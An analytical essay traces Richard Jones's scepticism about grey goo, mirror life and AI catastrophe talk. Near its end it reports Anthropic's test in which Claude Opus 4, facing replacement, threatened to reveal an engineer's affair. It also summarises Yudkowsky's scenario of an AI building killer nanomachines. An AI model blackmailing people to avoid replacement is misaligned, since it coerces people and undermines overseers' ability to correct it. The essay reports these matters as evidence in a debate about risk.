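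Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, concluded that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. He called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" and wished he had given it a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which he thought would have attracted less attention.

The argument about incentives applies to manufacturers but not to someone who wants a weapon. Phoenix and Drexler knew this. Drexler wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies, and Phoenix worried most about factories that could produce ordinary, non-replicating weapons in enormous numbers and start an arms race. Both had come to worry more about deliberate use than about accidents. If Jones's argument is correct, it applies to both accidents and deliberate use.

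The Foresight Institute's direct argument with Jones was about manufacturing. Jones doubted that a machine could make everything from a short list of simple operations, the way a computer builds every program from ones and zeros. Because different materials need different chemistry, he concluded that "matter is not digital". Christine Peterson, who had co-founded the institute with Drexler, replied in the institute's *Debate with "Soft Machines" continues*. She pointed out that atoms are discrete objects, that chemists can already describe a molecule in code by its atoms and bonds, and that this doesn't restrict a factory to one material.

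Peterson was right that the description is digital, but a list of atoms and bonds doesn't include the steps for assembling them, and Jones's difficulty was with those steps. Grey goo would face a similar difficulty in consuming material, because it would have to take apart whatever it landed on. Freitas recognised this and expected that such a machine would have to be very complex.

### Leaves and solar cells

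The best counterexample to Jones's first claim is Drexler's artificial plant with solar cells for leaves, since even the cells of the 1980s captured energy much better than leaves do. Crops typically store about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them in a year, and the best store 3 or 4 per cent during the growing season. Ordinary solar panels converted more than 10 per cent in 1986 and convert more than 20 per cent now. The comparison slightly favours the panel, because a plant stores its energy as sugar and a panel only makes electricity, but storage losses would not cancel the panel's advantage.

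Jones's view, on the Soft Machines blog, that evolution does best at the smallest scales is a partial answer. The first steps of photosynthesis fit it well. In dim light, nearly every photon a leaf's pigments absorb moves an electron. But a later step depends on another nanoscale machine, rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide from the air. Rubisco handles only a few molecules per second, whereas fast enzymes handle close to a million, and in many plants it picks up oxygen by mistake about one time in four. It evolved when the air contained hardly any oxygen, and in the billions of years since, evolution has improved it without replacing it. Some biochemists think rubisco is about as good as an enzyme of its type can be, because a faster version would make more mistakes. Even so, rubisco may be a case of evolution getting stuck with an early design at the scale where Jones least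 expected it.

However, a better energy collector is not necessarily a better organism, and grass would have outcompeted the solar cells of 1986. A leaf contains roughly 100 grams of dry matter per square metre and, at 1 per cent efficiency, takes about two weeks to capture as much energy as that material contains. A silicon panel weighs about a hundred times as much per square metre and takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it. It also cannot repair itself or make another panel.

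Drexler was thinking of something much lighter than a panel. Suppose an artificial leaf is as thin as a real one, takes Freitas's 100 megajoules per kilogram to build, and is 20 per cent efficient. In average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, it would collect 40 watts per square metre and recover the energy used to build it in about three days. On energy alone it would easily beat a plant. It would still need water and minerals, which often limit the growth of real plants more than light does, and it would have to get its carbon from air that is only about 0.04 per cent carbon dioxide. Nobody knows how to make a solar cell that grows from air and soil. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build Drexler's plant soon, but it isn't evidence that life is optimal.

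### Spreading without being better engineered

Drexler described the artificial foliage as "inedible", and this may matter more than its efficiency. In the 1920s prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, covered around 24 million hectares of eastern Australia. It displaced other plants without needing a better design, because it had left behind the insects that keep it under control in its native range. In 1926 the Australians released a South American moth whose caterpillars eat the cactus, and within about seven years most of the infestation was dead. The seaweed that Brown and Duguid used against Joy spread in much the same way as the cactus.

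Jones could reply that an invader with no enemies is fitter than its rivals, in Darwin's sense, and so meets his condition. That is true, but his evidence, the efficiency of ATP synthase, shows only how well evolution builds motors. Fitness also depends on what eats the organism, and an engineer might change that without improving any of the organism's parts.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues (2024) described a possible example, the mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. Some of them had previously hoped to make one themselves.

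Adamala and colleagues did not expect mirror bacteria to work any better than natural ones. On its own, a mirror bacterium would be "as feeble or robust" as the strain it was copied from. But the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, many predators might be unable to digest it, and immune systems that recognise molecules by their shape might largely fail to respond. They compared it to an invasive species with few natural predators. They could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and they recommended that nobody create one.

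Evolution could not have tested mirror life, because it works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. Jones had allowed for such a case in Physics World, where he wondered whether other schemes for life might have done better than the one that survived. The objection also predates *Soft Machines* by twelve years. A 1992 letter to Science said that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that some of the authors advise, quoted the letter in his opening remarks at a workshop in September 2025.

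Scientists disagree about how dangerous mirror life would be, and much of the disagreement is about whether it could find enough food. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a 2026 modelling study which found that a small population of mirror organisms would struggle to sustain itself, because it could digest little of what natural life produces. Adamala and colleagues had considered this problem, and thought that many environments contain enough nutrients with no handedness for common bacteria to grow.

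The immune system may also offer some defence against mirror microbes. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some natural bacteria have capsules containing right-handed amino acids, and that mammals can make antibodies against these. But the part of the immune response that depends on cutting proteins into pieces would probably fail, and the paper concludes that relying on the rest "is likely not ideal".

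Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, told Cara for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be "viable, competitive, or stable" outside carefully controlled conditions. Speakers at the September 2025 workshop were divided. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records their discussion without endorsing any of it, and the points it lists include a lack of significant evidence for assessing the threat.

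In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) treated the possibility as serious enough to plan for despite this uncertainty. They argued that governments have to act before the first mirror organism exists, because containing it afterwards may be impossible. Detection is therefore less reassuring than it was for Freitas, who could imagine sending out a fleet of defensive machines after the alarm. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes an optical test for mirror organisms, but Adamala and colleagues doubted that anyone could deploy mirror viruses or antibiotics widely enough to stop the spread.

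Jones was right to ask whether a new replicator could compete with existing life, and the modellers are still asking that question about mirror bacteria. But their answer depends on the bacteria's possible food sources and predators, and hardly at all on whether the bacteria are better machines than existing organisms.

### Artificial bacteria and the fear that remains

In 2014, Nick Beckstead interviewed Jones on a related subject for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was considering whether nanotechnology might cause a global catastrophe. The charity evaluator GiveWell published notes of the interview as *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014*.

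Jones still thought that molecular manufacturing was unlikely to outperform organisms at their own tasks. He accepted that it might produce dangerous weapons, but found many existing ones more frightening, and expected cheap military robots to become a threat much sooner. He also doubted that nanofactories would make weapons cheaply, since the price would have to cover the cost of developing them. He still saw no route from soft machines to hard ones, but said he could not rule one out on specific technical grounds.

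Beckstead also discussed with Jones what a funder might support. With £100 million, Jones would have hired theorists to study molecular machines and chemists to find ways of powering them. He would also have considered how to produce something like artificial bacteria, which according to the notes "would be in some ways similar to grey goo". He meant this as a suggestion for research, not a warning, and thought that discussing the goals of nanotechnology was more useful at that stage than protecting against its risks. Artificial bacteria need not be dangerous, and most would probably be weaker than natural ones. Still, Jones's nearest realistic equivalent to grey goo was a soft machine that resembles life, and his objections to gears and bearings do not apply to it.

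Jones's argument works best against the grey goo of the tabloids, in which rigid machines escape from a laboratory and consume the world within days because diamond is a better material than protein. A diamond replicator would have to feed and copy itself in warm, dirty water, and nobody has a design that could. If someone did build one, it might survive despite being less efficient than a bacterium, because it would have no natural enemies. Jones's forecast has also held up so far. In 2004 he predicted that it would take at least 20 years before anyone could out-engineer evolution, and nobody had done so by 2024, when the warning about mirror bacteria appeared.

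Jones did much less to remove the fear of a replicator made from the same kinds of parts as a living cell, but different in some way that protects it from predators and disease. It would probably spread over years, and would harm other organisms by infecting them or taking their food, without turning them all into copies of itself. Someone would have to make it on purpose, though they might release it by mistake.

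## From grey goo to superintelligence: Jones on catastrophe talk, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Jones gave a lecture at University College London on how to innovate responsibly, and wrote it up on Soft Machines as *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*. His first example of irresponsible innovation was grey goo, which fits the familiar picture of a mad scientist. He thought the scenario "very unlikely in the coming decades", and he wondered "whose purposes are served by this kind of existential risk discourse". An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

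Jones's earlier argument was about whether grey goo could happen. He now made a social claim, that talk of extreme futures makes a technology seem more important than it is and distracts from the problems it already causes. About a decade later he applied this claim to superintelligent AI. He also made a technical claim, logically independent of the social one, that the Singularity depends on a kind of nanotechnology that nobody knows how to build.

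### Catastrophe as publicity

Jones suggested in the lecture that fields of science can have bubbles, much as house prices do. He took the idea from Monika Gisler and Didier Sornette, who had argued that enthusiasts for the Human Genome Project encouraged each other into a commitment that no ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have justified. Such a bubble needs some interesting science to start it. Supporters then announce the next industrial revolution, forecast markets worth billions and warn that the country must not fall behind. Jones thought that worried observers help to inflate the bubble too, because their descriptions of the end of the world make the field seem more significant. He invited readers to compare his list of symptoms with what people had written about several fields, including nanotechnology, graphene and AI.

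This is a plausible account of how publicity works, but it doesn't show that a warning is false. Companies that build flood defences benefit from warnings about floods, even when those warnings are true. Nor does a bubble show that a technology is worthless. Jones pointed out that one bubble financed Britain's railways and another much of the internet's optical fibre. He had also worked out from the physics that the danger of grey goo was remote before he asked who gained from discussing it. When the size of a risk is still disputed, asking about motives first skips the harder work of assessing the risk.

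Jones did take some warnings of disaster seriously. In the same lecture, he said people should worry about research that could make existing pathogens more dangerous, recreate historical ones or produce new ones.

### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had made a more careful version of the complaint. Jones met him outside Edinburgh, at a working group on the ethics of human enhancement. According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann began by saying that he wasn't really in favour of studying the subject at all. He gave his reasons in *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007).

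Nordmann objected to a way of reasoning he called "foreshortening the conditional", in which the "if" drops out. Suppose someone says that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for an age of global abundance. The speaker wants people to act now on something that may never happen. Once they start discussing how an economy should work when goods are almost free, they have stopped asking whether molecular manufacturing is achievable.

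The discussion makes the technology look more credible, and even inevitable, since serious people are evidently preparing for it. It also takes up time that those people could have spent on technologies that are already changing the world. Nordmann thought this a real loss because ethical concern is scarce.

His clearest example was ageing. He accepted that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he rejected the inference that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, no matter how unlikely the research is to succeed.

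Nordmann accepted talk about the future as long as people examined the "if" it depends on. His example, in a footnote, was the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. People who hear this ask whether the trends are likely to continue and whether anyone can stop them, rather than starting work on a new ethics for a submerged country, and they can look for answers in present evidence. Nordmann also wanted people to separate what the laws of nature allow from what humans can build, as Jones had done with Drexler's machines.

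Nordmann's position faces Collingridge's dilemma, which Jones described in his 2014 lecture but didn't raise against Nordmann. While a technology is young, people can still steer it but can't tell where it will lead. By the time they know, they depend on it too much to change course, as happened with the car. Anyone who waits for a problem to appear therefore misses the period when steering is easiest. Nordmann partly escapes the dilemma, because people can study feasibility early, and he backed a call for a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. But an early study may not settle the question, and in the meantime a small chance of enormous harm can deserve some attention, even if attention is scarce.

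### What crowded out what

Jones's 2005 account of the public debate about nanotechnology, on Soft Machines, does not fit very well with Nordmann's argument, which implies that fantastic fears should have displaced ordinary ones. Scientists and business people were openly ridiculing grey goo by then, and Jones thought nanoparticle toxicity, a problem of the present, was getting too much attention. He thought it crowded out broader questions, such as where treating illness ends and enhancing people begins. He cited James Wilsdon, a British writer on science policy, who had warned that debates about science tend to end up as debates about risk assessment alone.

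When nanotechnology became controversial around 2003, its supporters feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, partly because of grey goo and comparisons between nanoparticles and asbestos. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a public debate early enough to influence decisions, and campaign groups, the government and research councils organised many public discussions between 2005 and 2008. In his 2014 lecture, Jones said that these had affected funding, led to "some better decisions", and avoided the bitterness of the argument over crops.

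Jones was not a neutral judge, since he had chaired the science advisory panel for one of these exercises, a citizens' jury supported by Greenpeace, the *Guardian* and a Cambridge research centre. Fear of another fight like the one over crops might also have been enough to start the discussions without grey goo. Still, if he is even roughly right, the fear of grey goo, though far-fetched, did not stop people from discussing real problems and may have encouraged them to.

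Nordmann was writing mainly about professional ethicists, and his complaint may be more accurate about them. He and Arie Rip restated it in 2009, in a passage quoted by Armin Grunwald, who also writes on the ethics of nanotechnology. They complained that most nanoethics was "too futuristic", with its interest in devices that read thoughts, and neglected gradual developments of more ethical importance. Grunwald accepted that if they were right, large parts of the field were misguided. Whether they were right depends on how ethicists spent their time, which the history of the public debate can't show.

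The statistician Cosma Shalizi read *Engines of Creation* around 1990 and was convinced, but had stopped believing in Drexler's kind of nanotechnology by 2004. In *Nanotechnology*, a web page begun in 1995 and updated in July 2026, Shalizi still praises the book as "intellectually serious speculation". Shalizi thinks real nanotechnology would have arrived later or not at all without Drexler's vision. Nordmann objected that speculation uses up attention, but it can also attract people who go on to do useful and quite different work.

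### From transhumanism to the Rationalists

In January 2016 Jones collected some of his essays in a 54-page e-book, *Against Transhumanism*. In the title of the blog post announcing it, he called transhumanism "technically wrong, ideologically suspect, and damaging to the way we talk about technology". The essays cover molecular nanotechnology, the origins of transhumanism, and the idea of uploading minds into computers. Nanotechnology and uploading are linked because the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others expected nanobots to read out the state of the brain.

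Giulio Prisco, who sympathises with transhumanism, reviewed the e-book and then discussed it with Jones in the comments. When a reader of the review suggested that Jones was a transhumanist without knowing it, Jones replied that he was "much too much of a miserable git" for that. Prisco thought Jones was open to even the most visionary technologies arriving eventually and denied only that they were imminent. Prisco agreed that they were not. This is a fair reading of Jones on the physics, but it leaves out his other complaint, that such remote hopes should not have much influence on what people do now.

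Jones returned to this complaint on his blog, Soft Machines, in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of *More Everything Forever* by the astrophysicist and writer Adam Becker. He probably posted it in late 2025 or early 2026, since it follows his round-up of 2025 and he called the book one of the two best new ones he had read that year. The book is about what Becker calls "the ideology of technological salvation", the belief that technology will solve every human problem, make its inventors rich and free people from ageing and death. Jones had met believers in 2005 at a Foresight Institute weekend in San Francisco, some of them dot-com millionaires. Twenty years later, he wrote, the believers had hundreds of billions of dollars and direct influence on the American government.

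The review also covers the Rationalists, a movement that grew up around blogs such as Less Wrong and began to explore how the Singularity might go wrong. Jones applied Nordmann's argument to them, writing that extreme scenarios displace the real problems that new technologies are starting to cause. He also objected to a related kind of utilitarianism in which climate change and nuclear war matter less than the welfare of people centuries from now. He did not mention grey goo in the review, so readers have to draw the direct comparison between grey goo and AI catastrophe themselves, by reading the review alongside the 2014 lecture.

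Jones gave no evidence that worry about superintelligence had reduced anyone's concern about other things. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of the idea in 2025, in survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. This counts against Jones on public opinion, but it is weaker evidence about governments and foundations, which have fixed budgets and have to choose.

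Becker's critics could fairly complain that the review groups together people who want very different things. Someone can fear a superintelligence without expecting to live forever, admiring Silicon Valley's billionaires or thinking climate change unimportant. Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence want to stop companies from building it, so they are probably not trying to promote it.

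### Does a superintelligence need nanotechnology?

Jones made his technical case in the Soft Machines piece *The slow road to digital matter*, which probably dates from the first half of 2026. He started with the timetable in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, superhuman AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. Kurzweil's argument needed the nanotechnology because intelligence alone gives a machine no control over matter. If software could direct the assembly of anything, atom by atom, intelligence would be enough to remake the physical world.

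Jones wrote that nobody can doubt the huge progress in AI, whatever they think about where it is heading. But Drexler's nanotechnology has hardly advanced. In an earlier interview in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones said that a design program called NanoEngineer had brought some progress on the first three of his six challenges, but this seemed to have stopped around 2008. He knew of no progress on the motor or on the openings in the sealed casing.

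Drexler's supporters often blame the American scientific establishment for the lack of progress on his ideas. One of them, Josh Hall, has said that a billion dollars a year for a decade would have been enough. Jones agreed that American scientists had treated Drexler unfairly, and called him "interestingly wrong". But American quarrels did not constrain scientists in Europe, Japan or China, and if the work were easy, Jones would have expected China to have done it by now. This is a good reply to a claim of conspiracy, but a weaker one to the possibility that every country neglected an expensive idea for the same reasons.

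Jones put more weight on the explanation that Drexler had learned the wrong lesson from biology. The approaches to nanotechnology that did advance work more like cells. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in chemistry for molecular motors, and Ned Seeman founded a field that uses DNA to make structures to a digital specification. The covid vaccines from Moderna and BioNTech relied on self-assembling particles to carry their messenger RNA. Jones concluded that AI might plausibly overcome a purely political obstacle, but that if the design principles were wrong, "it's not clear that AI will help".

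This last step is the weakest part of his argument, because an AI system could work with proteins and DNA instead of repeating Drexler's mistake. AI has already helped a great deal with both. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

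Those genomes are only around 5,000 letters long and closely follow the pattern of a known virus. A virus also needs a cell's machinery to copy itself, so these are far from the artificial bacteria that Jones discussed with Beckstead in 2014. But they are soft machines that multiply, and AI helped to design them. No one has had comparable success with diamond gears. AI might help with those too, by running the simulations of warm, wobbling parts that Jones asked for in 2005, though the simulations could just as well prove him right.

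Designing a molecule is also only part of the work. In his 2014 lecture, Jones argued that innovation is fast in the digital world, slower in materials and slowest in biology. Despite remarkable advances in basic biology, the cost of developing a new drug had doubled every nine years for sixty years, rising about a hundredfold. If slow experiments and trials are the bottleneck, better designs will shorten development by less than their quality suggests. This supports Jones's doubt about Kurzweil's dates, but it is no reason to doubt that AI will help.

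A superintelligence might not need new nanotechnology. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has imagined a million humanoid robots running mines, lorries and factories to build more robots. Jones was scathing about this in a post that appears on the same page as Soft Machines' *Anglofuturism and the Shock of the Old*. He pointed out that nobody automates a chemical plant by having a humanoid robot open the valves and stir the tanks. The plant's own equipment does the work, and the factories that make AI chips already run almost without human hands. That is a good objection to Altman's robots, but it also means that software already controls a lot of matter. An AI system could affect more of it by paying or persuading people.

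### How far the comparison goes

Some arguments that AI will kill everyone did involve nanotechnology. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Less Wrong, imagined an AI that orders proteins from online laboratories and persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and air and spread around the world. This is very close to grey goo, although these machines are designed to kill people. The scenario also depends on getting from soft, wet machines to hard, dry ones, the sixth of Jones's challenges.

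Jones's objections would seriously damage the case for AI extinction if it depended on this story, but Yudkowsky offered the story only as an example. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that the outcome is easier to predict than how it would come about, and their book's story includes an engineered virus. Jones's physical arguments do not rule out viruses, and he has worried about dangerous pathogens himself. He could still complain that saying "it would find some way" lets them avoid the practical details that proved Drexler's timetable wrong. Brown and Duguid had made much the same complaint about Joy.

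The bigger difference is that nobody had built the machines that grey goo concerned, whereas AI systems exist and people can test them. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic described one such test in its safety report on the model Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails suggesting that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic had invented the people and designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or acceptance. This result is very far from extinction, but it is evidence about the "if" in Nordmann's sense, and there was no such evidence for grey goo in 2003. Researchers who measure what AI systems can do, and whether they follow instructions, are asking the kind of question that people ask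 about warming trends and the Netherlands.

One of Nordmann's examples from 2007 was that if machines gain ever greater agency, we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible. Changing the law this way still sounds odd, but machines with growing agency are no longer as far-fetched as immortality or mind-reading. Jones, following Becker, noted that people used to assume artificial general intelligence would have agency and some kind of consciousness, while Silicon Valley now often uses the term for any machine that can do all economically productive work. He was right that the definition has become slippery. But a system doesn't need to be conscious to do damage, and the model in Anthropic's test made its threats whether or not it experienced making them.

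Jones is also less certain about AI than the tone of his review suggests. In his round-up of 2025 on Soft Machines, he described three scenarios from that May for AI's effect on the economy. In the first, AI improves itself until its owners have unprecedented power. In the second, it is a useful technology that raises productivity slowly, and in the third, the investment bubble bursts and damages the financial system. He did not say which he expected, and wrote that nobody knows how the story will play out, "least of all me". He gave a physical argument for calling grey goo very unlikely, but he has not offered a physical argument against superintelligence.
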